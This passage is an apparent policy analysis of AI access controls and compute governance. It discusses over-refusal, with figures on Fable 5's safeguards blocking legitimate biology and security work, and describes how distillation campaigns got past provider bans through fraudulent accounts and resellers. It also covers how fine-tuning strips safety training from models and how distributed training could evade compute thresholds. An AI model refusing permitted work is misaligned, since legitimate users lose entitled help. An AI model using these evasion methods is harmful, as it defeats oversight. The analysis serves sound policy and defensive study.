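At launch, Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and almost all the people affected were probably legitimate users. If one in 10,000 sessions were malicious (an invented figure) and the safeguards intervened in 500 of those 10,000, at least 499 of the 500 would belong to legitimate users.

The average also hides differences between users. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist could hardly use it for work, while a novelist might never have seen an intervention. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update in August reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing ordinary questions about health and education. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic's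 cybersecurity safeguards also intervened about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool.

These percentages are reductions from an earlier rate, so they don't show what share of legitimate requests the safeguards still block. They also depend on what counts as a mistake. In its test report for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier isn't intended to block. Anthropic intends to block professional virology, so a refusal to an honest vaccine researcher doesn't count as a false positive. Anthropic also acknowledges in the report that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to intervene than those of the less capable Opus 5.

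Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, gives a more direct measure of the performance lost to safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Both use the same underlying model, so much of the five-point gap probably comes from Fable's stricter safeguards, which hand some tasks to a weaker model. The loss would be smaller for a user whose work never involves security and far larger for a penetration tester.

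Users lose less than they would from a flat refusal, because they still get an answer from a capable model. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls the safeguards overeager but notes that anyone who dislikes them can keep using Opus 4.8 on the old terms. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months.

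The case for restriction is strongest in biology. Anthropic's tests indicate that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful requests can also look just like legitimate research. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. When a classifier can't distinguish the two from the text of a request, checking who is asking is better than making the classifier stricter.

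Broad restrictions are more self-defeating in cybersecurity, because defenders need to find the same vulnerabilities as attackers, and software becomes safer each time defenders find one first. Anthropic moved toward a narrower restriction with Fable 5.1, which anyone can use to look for vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. A skilled attacker can still write the exploit without help, but this restriction burdens fewer honest users than a ban on the whole subject would.

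## How did rival laboratories copy models through restricted access?

American companies say Chinese AI laboratories have collected tens of millions of answers from the companies' models, which the laboratories weren't allowed to use. These campaigns are the best-documented test of access controls so far, and the controls did badly. Most of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest in the matter, but several have separately reported similar methods.

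### Anthropic's account

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes how three Chinese companies still had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| | DeepSeek | Moonshot | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Over 150,000 | Over 3.4 million | Over 13 million |
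| Main targets | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions | Coding, use of software tools, computer vision | Coding, use of software tools |
| Evidence of who was responsible | Data attached to requests led to particular researchers | The same kind of data matched senior staff's public profiles | The same kind of data, the infrastructure, and timing that fit the company's product plans |

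The laboratories got in through resellers, which run large numbers of accounts with Anthropic and with cloud companies that offer Claude, and sell access to people who can't get it directly. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. The bans therefore had almost no effect on the laboratories.

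Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. A single request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning is unremarkable, but Anthropic saw variations on such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at synchronized times. Many of their prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning, which teaches a model trained on the responses how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself.

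Anthropic identified who was responsible by comparing internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, and other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of its conclusions. It succeeded partly because the copiers were careless and left a trail to senior laboratory staff. There may have been other campaigns that Anthropic did not find.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

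### Fewer than 700 exchanges per account

The three companies' figures add up to about 16.55 million exchanges:

16,550,000 / 24,000 ≈ 690 exchanges per account

Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute on its lowest paid tier, so an account could send the average of 690 requests in 14 minutes if they were short. Usage varied a lot, though. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges on each. But a software company with several programmers could easily use Claude that much.

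A later campaign was larger and lasted about six weeks. In a letter to two senators in June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of generating 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives the dates as April 22 to June 5, or 45 days:

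28,800,000 / 25,000 ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

1,150 / 45 ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

Even a limit of 50 requests a day would not have affected an account with average use. A limit of 10 would have forced the operators to find 64,000 accounts instead of 25,000, but it would also have made Claude useless to most paying customers.

A provider therefore has to find out which accounts belong together. It can start with shared payment details, devices and network addresses, but a determined copier can hide these. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) examines whether the provider could link accounts using only the content of their requests. Such monitoring can detect many accounts moving to the same topic at the same time, but it can't show why they did so, and a customer that tests a model from ten accounts looks like a copier. In the traffic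 log the paper analyzes, coordination among honest users doubled from one period to another, so a provider would have to keep adjusting its alarms.

Anthropic has also reported campaigns that relayed real users' requests. These requests are harder to recognize because they come from people with their own reasons for asking. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct copying may be simple enough to stop, but that buying conversations from third parties is harder to prevent.

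### OpenAI and the September advisory

OpenAI made similar accusations on February 12, 2026, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with China. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quotes its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its restrictions, including by using "obfuscated third-party routers". OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically. According to Taipei Times (2026), it called this an attempt to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its models.

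On September 8, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The three US agencies describe a gray market of resellers known as "transfer stations", systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among teams of developers.

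The advisory supports Anthropic's description of the methods, but its details may not all be reliable. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data, but they don't estimate that cost.

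The U.S. agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the government directed the companies. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that official documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to copy American models.

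### How copied answers replace chips

A laboratory short of chips can buy answers from a model that someone else trained. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a team can save the answer to an expensive query and reuse it in training. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

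The 2026 campaigns were far larger. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost $6 million, and resellers charge much less than the official price. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, training once on all of them would take:

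6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

That is only about 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training compute. The job would take four and a half days on 760 H100s, about as many as a foreign data center can supply to Chinese companies without a US license. A failure of access controls therefore weakens the other layers. The copier gains some of the ability that an American company used its compute to create, but adds almost nothing to the total counted under a training-compute threshold, and its cloud provider would see an ordinary training job.

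Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives perhaps the best independent estimate of how much copying helps. It suggests that distillation could let a laboratory come close to frontier performance on a broad range of tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If copying cut the compute needed by a factor of four (an illustrative figure), a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a factor of two and a half.

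Epoch AI describes its evidence on the savings from distillation as patchy. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models produced several-fold savings on a test of graduate-level science and far larger ones on a mathematics test. Larger students came closer to R1, which scored 71.5% on the science test. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A laboratory that copies a model this way therefore still needs enough chips to train a large model of its own.

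It also needs chips for reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that most of the compute in this stage goes to generating attempts, which must come from the model being trained, not its teacher.

Anthropic concludes that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip controls. It argues that much of the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls don't work. It adds that large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. The first argument is reasonable, but the second is weak, because training on the copied answers takes very little compute. Chip controls limit what a laboratory can do before and after it copies a model, but they do little to limit the copying.

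Lambert also favors chip controls. He thinks restricting chip sales would accomplish more than trying to stop distillation, because smuggling tens of thousands of chips is far harder than getting access to a forbidden model.

### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

The US agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

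The figures for DeepSeek don't fit the strongest version of the American claim. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a language model and suspects a small team was running an experiment. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of copying several other companies' models too, but they don't say how much it took from each. Lambert thinks the much larger amounts that Moonshot and MiniMax collected could have meaningfully improved their models.

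In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that copying is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Copied answers can give a model a start in a new area, but much work remains, and the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He doubts that Anthropic's Fable 5 affected Moonshot's Kimi K3, because the timing was too tight. The agencies, however, say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Moonshot could have collected the data and still gained little from it.

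Other observers also think the effect is smaller than Washington suggests. The China analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in April that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to real innovations in Chinese laboratories' published research. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) says that answers from frontier models are very useful for teaching a model to reason, but argues that Chinese laboratories wouldn't suffer massively without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies. Even the White House memo that condemned the campaigns in April acknowledged that copies don't match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*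 (2026).

The sceptics have the stronger argument, though copying probably saves some laboratories a lot of time and money. The number of answers a company collects reflects its effort but doesn't measure how much its model improved. Only the laboratories could measure the benefit directly, by training the same model with and without the copied answers.

At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also alleged a double standard.

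Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and uses it to make smaller versions of its own models. It objects to the fake accounts and broken terms of service, which the Chinese defense doesn't address. The charge of hypocrisy is stronger. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it downloaded pirated books to train its models. The settlement is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether its access controls worked.

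### Countermeasures

In February, Anthropic described new classifiers and tools for linking coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people had used most often to set up fraudulent accounts. It began sharing technical signs of copying with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities.

There is little evidence that these measures reduced copying overall. The Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced them and was larger than the three earlier campaigns combined. Anthropic may have become quicker at detecting campaigns, since it wrote to the senators only five days after this one ended. But by then the operators had already collected 28.8 million exchanges, which Anthropic could not recover by closing the accounts.

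The September advisory instead recommends that providers give suspected copiers less useful answers, and do so secretly because a copier that knew could switch to another account. For example, a model might show less of its reasoning or vary its style. Providers would tell safety researchers and outside evaluators, but not ordinary customers they wrongly suspected. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that such customers would get worse answers with no way of knowing. The agencies also report that copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect such defenses.

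Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, studied a method that alters a model's output to make it less useful for training a copy. They found that whether the method counts as effective depends on assumptions about the copier, including how many queries it can make, how much other data it has and how it can interact with the model. They warn that testing a defense against an unrealistically weak copier can create a false sense of security.

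*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defense against networks of accounts. A model's word choices are partly random, so accounts that ask similar questions normally get independent answers. The provider would link these random choices across accounts. Each account would still get answers of the usual quality and variety, while the combined collection would contain less new information, so adding accounts would improve the copier's model more slowly. Honest customers wouldn't be penalized, and the provider wouldn't need to identify the copier. But one of the paper's main experiments used 50 accounts, compared with 25,000 in the Alibaba campaign.

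Sharing information between companies could help, because a copier that spreads its requests over several providers may look harmless to each. Chan reports that American laboratories have started to do this. SecureWorld notes that competing laboratories have no established system for it. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Anthropic has asked the government to clarify how much information antitrust law lets laboratories share.

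Just Security argues that technical defenses can't stop copying while the companies responsible face almost no penalty. It proposes putting those companies on the Entity List, then imposing wider sanctions if they continue. These measures would punish the laboratory as well as the accounts it used, but Chinese companies have evaded earlier listings by creating new subsidiaries within weeks. China has also promised countermeasures if the United States acts against its AI companies over distillation.

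Existing export controls fit the problem poorly. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official: "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model." An API is the connection through which customers' software sends requests to a model. The June order against Anthropic treated access as an export, but the government lifted it, and the November rule on chips doesn't cover queries to a finished model.

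A provider could make copying much harder by offering its best model only to vetted customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos. It could also stop selling API access and offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling API access soon, because it is such a basic part of the business.

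## What lies beyond the reach of all three layers?

Even if every AI company vetted its customers perfectly, people could get a capable model without dealing with an AI company or a cloud company. They could download one, train one on smuggled or Chinese chips, spread the training over many small sites, or steal the weights. A training-compute threshold may still legally apply to some of these projects, but it relies on developers to report themselves.

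### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind. If that gap holds, people shut out by access controls could get a new ability from an open-weight model about eight months later. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April 2026, so at that pace an open-weight model of similar ability would appear around December. The gap for hacking ability could be longer or shorter than the overall gap.

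The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on how much memory its weights take up:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least 11 H100s, which have 80 GB of memory each. Many users shrink models by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely and makes the models somewhat less accurate. At half a byte per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 203 GB and fits on three H100s. A model with 9 billion parameters would take up 4.5 GB at that precision, which a good laptop can hold. Gomes points out that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run quantized models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see what they do.

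*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that publishing a model's weights doesn't immediately spread its abilities on a large scale, because running it at scale takes specialized chips that most people can't afford. This limits someone who wants thousands of hacking agents working at once, but not someone who needs one good answer about a weapon.

The safeguards that developers train into a model are easy to remove once its weights are public. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples undid a model's safety training, and a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that removing safeguards takes minutes. Such fine-tuning uses far less compute than the EU's threshold for modified models, which is a third of the original training compute.

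Gomes still opposes restricting open-weight models, partly because closed models have the same weakness. The ten-example experiment also worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's service for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI can inspect the examples that customers submit, filter the modified model's answers, or stop offering fine-tuning, whereas nobody can impose these controls on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

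Gomes's argument about dependence is better. By one count he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with GPUs, the chips most used for AI. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. For a government that can't train its own model, an open-weight one may be the only AI system it can fully control. Gomes expects that without open-weight models, people would depend on foreign clouds or move out of auditors' sight.

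The evidence for this last prediction is indirect. It is mostly chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Neither shows what people do when a developer decides not to publish a model. Auditors also can't see what someone does with an open-weight model at home, so publishing the weights creates the lack of oversight that Gomes wants to avoid. And a restriction could cover only the few most dangerous models, leaving many others that a ministry could use to translate documents or answer citizens' questions.

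A more practical objection is that a government can restrict only the developers within its reach. An American or European ban wouldn't stop DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish some of the leading open-weight models.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 870 times the capacity that the November rule lets a foreign data center supply to Chinese companies without a license.

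Epoch AI estimated the number of chips diverted to China in two ways. The first started from public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch guessed that about a quarter of all diversion comes to light, which would imply a total of 1.1 million. It lowered this estimate to about 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. The second method multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000.

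The least certain number is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI based its guess partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

Other evidence points to smuggling on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is large. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable.

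In the largest case, US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to divert servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Epoch AI puts the value of the Nvidia servers involved at $2.5 billion, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The group allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left for China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

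On December 8, prosecutors added a Chinese executive to the case. They allege that he financed servers for the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, helped coordinate their shipment to China, and used his own companies as a front (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). According to the Justice Department, one of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. No court has yet tested these claims, because he and one original defendant are fugitives and another is awaiting trial.

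Megaspeed was already under suspicion. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. The 50,000 missing chips would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Epoch AI counted them separately from the Super Micro servers, but if the new charges are true, the two cases are connected and some chips may have been counted twice.

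Customer checks by cloud companies would not have helped in the Megaspeed case, because Megaspeed was itself the cloud company under suspicion. That left Nvidia and the US government to stop the sales, and both were slow. The government may have suspected Megaspeed from 2024, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. Nvidia says it did so voluntarily, without a formal order or an Entity List designation. The criminal investigation became official only in November 2026 (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

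Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his account within two days. In a statement prepared for two House committees on December 1, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

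The House committee's Republicans said Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed. This matters because export law often depends on what the seller knew or deliberately avoided finding out.

### China's other sources of chips

China also makes its own AI chips, mainly through Huawei, but so far only in small numbers. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, or about 1% to 2% as much computing power. The institute also calculates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

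Legal sales could supply China with much more computing power than Huawei does. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that BIS's case-by-case licensing policy of January 2026 could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia H200s, with about four times the computing power that China could manufacture that year. It calculated that without any exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would reduce this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. These figures describe what the policy could allow, not what Nvidia has delivered.

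China already has enough chips to exceed every compute threshold now in law. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two analysts' estimates of its total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the first of which includes Western chips rented through the cloud. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 98,000 H100s for a month, less than 4% of either total. Chip controls therefore limit how many large runs Chinese companies can do and how many users they can serve afterwards, but they can't keep China from training a frontier-scale model.

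### Training on many small sites

A developer that has enough chips, but wants to hide them, could spread them over many small sites. This used to be impractical because chips training the same model have to exchange results about once a second. For a model of 160 billion parameters at two bytes each, a full exchange is 320 GB. A home internet connection of 100 megabits per second would need about seven hours to send it:

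(320 × 10^9 × 8 bits) / (10^8 bits per second) = 25,600 seconds

A family of methods called DiLoCo makes such exchanges rarer and smaller. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and trains it for many steps on its own share of the data. The sites then send each other compressed records of how their copies have changed, average the changes, and continue training from the result. Compressing these records 150-fold cuts the transfer time from seven hours to about three minutes, and in newer versions the sites keep training during the transfer. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work.

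*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, published in May 2026, simulates how far an evader could get with these methods under difficult conditions:

- No site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit above which one proposed international agreement would require registration.
- The sites are connected by consumer internet at 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second.
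- The evader has about two years to train a model.
- The authorities are actively searching, using satellite images, heat, power and water use, internet traffic and physical inspections.

The table shows the cheapest setup the simulation found for each target. Distributed training wastes compute, so the last column gives the amount a single, well-planned cluster would need to train an equally good model.

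| Target | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The study concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only sites too small to register. The conclusion is convincing for 10^24 FLOP, fairly convincing for 10^25 and doubtful for 10^26. At the top of the range, an evader would spend $3.8 billion on a model about as good as one trained on a single cluster with GPT-4's training compute. This is partly because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the evader has to train a smaller one on far more data than is efficient. According to the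 study, the last column of its table is too harsh on moderate cases, because developers often choose smaller models anyway to save money on inference.

There may not be enough data for the largest run either. At the simulation's 39% efficiency, the sites would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the standard formula, training a model of 180 billion parameters with that much compute would take about 235 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The simulation assumes that the evader has all the good data it needs.

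No one has come close to this scale in practice. The largest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. It matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B with far fewer training tokens, and its chips spent 94.5% of the time computing rather than waiting for data. But the simulation's main assumptions rest on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, while the largest simulated runs use thousands.

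The two-year limit is also generous, because it assumes that an international agreement has slowed AI progress enough for a model to still be worth having after two years of training. At today's pace, by the study's calculations, a run that started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake any run longer than about four and a half months. Finishing the 10^25 run in that time would take at least five times as many sites.

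Few developers have a reason to go to such trouble now. Renting enough H100s for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so spending $31 million on hidden hardware to avoid notifying the European Commission would make little sense. It would make more sense if a law banned the training run, or if the developer couldn't get chips legally. A company avoiding the US rule on rented chips would have a much easier task than the simulated evader, since it could rent about 700 H100s at each unlinked site instead of 16.

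Dividing a run among cloud companies is a form of structuring. Ansari cites a calculation that training BLOOM, an open model that took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory be split into 58 jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Each provider would see a small, ordinary job. Kryś and colleagues think exchanging data infrequently makes this much more feasible, because the rented machines no longer need fast links. Infrequent exchanges also make the traffic harder to recognize. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1, an early distributed model, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and an evader could vary the interval.

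Cloud companies could find such a run more easily if they shared information. They could add up the chip-hours rented by customers with the same owners to find the job's true size. If the evader used a different shell company at each provider, the providers could compare how much data each customer's machines sent and which internet addresses they contacted. Machines at five providers that regularly exchanged similar amounts of data would warrant investigation. An evader could hide the addresses by routing traffic through intermediaries, but would find it harder to hide that the machines were communicating.

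Private sites are harder to find this way. The simulated sites need less than 40 megabits per second, well below the average American household's download speed, so monitoring by internet providers would be nearly useless, according to the study. The study considers informants more promising, because hundreds of sites need many installers and technicians, any of whom could report the operation for a reward. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay people who report chip smuggling, and the study suggests a similar program for secret training runs.

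It also proposes limiting the memory of unregistered sites as well as their speed. Older chips such as the A100 have a lot of memory for their speed, so an evader can fit a larger model into a site without exceeding a limit on speed alone. A memory limit of 1,280 GB, the memory of 16 H100s, would raise the cost of the 10^25 run by about half. The study rates this limit, like surprise inspections, as moderately effective even against states.

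### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights gets a trained model without renting chips or doing any training that a compute threshold would cover. The thief can also switch off the developer's filters and account limits. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged a Chinese national over an alleged plan to steal proprietary AI technology. Public cases like this are weak evidence of how often finished models have been stolen, since a capable thief would try to leave no trace.

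The size of a model's weights gives the developer some protection against theft. Copying the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B takes under two hours at a gigabit per second, but it would take 81 days if the developer let only 10 GB a day leave the server holding the weights. The developer would then have far more time to notice the theft, though an employee with permission to move the weights could get around the limit.

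Developers could also keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a chip's protected area. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that this technology did not yet support running a job across several AI chips, which frontier models require.

Stolen weights lose value quickly. If open-weight models are eight months behind, a thief gains at most about eight months over someone who waits for an open model to catch up. That could be long enough to do great damage with a model that finds software vulnerabilities, and a government may value those months highly. The thief also needs chips to run the model at scale, so chip controls limit what the thief can do with it even after every other control has failed.

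### Controls inside the chips

Smuggling, secret training and large-scale use of stolen models all depend on unmonitored chips. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates how close such controls are to being usable, with "near-term" meaning that they need engineering work but no basic research.

| Control | How it would work | Readiness in April 2026 |
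|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Records each chip's owner from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location check | Measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server | Near-term in software, more research needed for strong tamper resistance |
| Metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | More research needed |
| Off-switch | Stops the chip unless it regularly receives a valid license | More research needed |
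| Remote disabling | Lets an authority withhold the license from a smuggled chip | More research needed, politically speculative |
| Limit on links between chips | Keeps chips from forming a large cluster without permission | Speculative |

Location checks are the best prospect because they are cheap and rely on a physical limit. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be slow. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million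 in total over several years.

Such a check would help against the methods alleged in the Super Micro case. A replica server can pass a visual inspection, but it doesn't contain the chip's secret key. If 50,000 chips stopped responding, the manufacturer would know within days and could refuse to sell the owner any more. But the check wouldn't show where the chips had gone, and the owner could claim they were broken or in storage.

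Off-switches would go further by making a smuggled chip useless. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip would each block an essential function unless they received a valid license. Ten thousand of them would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Another design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already uses the basic idea in processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Making the lock resist an owner who has the chip in a laboratory is much harder.

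Ansari argues that the locks can be imperfect as long as breaking them costs a company more than obeying the rules. A government could probably open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical. The greater danger is that a government could secretly insert a flaw during design or manufacturing, which would weaken every chip in a production run. Ansari therefore compares the goal to that of nuclear inspections, which aim to ensure that cheating leaves evidence.

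The political objections to remote disabling are probably harder to overcome than the technical ones. A country that bought such chips would give the United States, or whoever held the keys, the power to shut down its data centers. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip would ease buyers' fears, but no one has worked out such a system in detail. Buyers who didn't trust it would have a new reason to choose Huawei.

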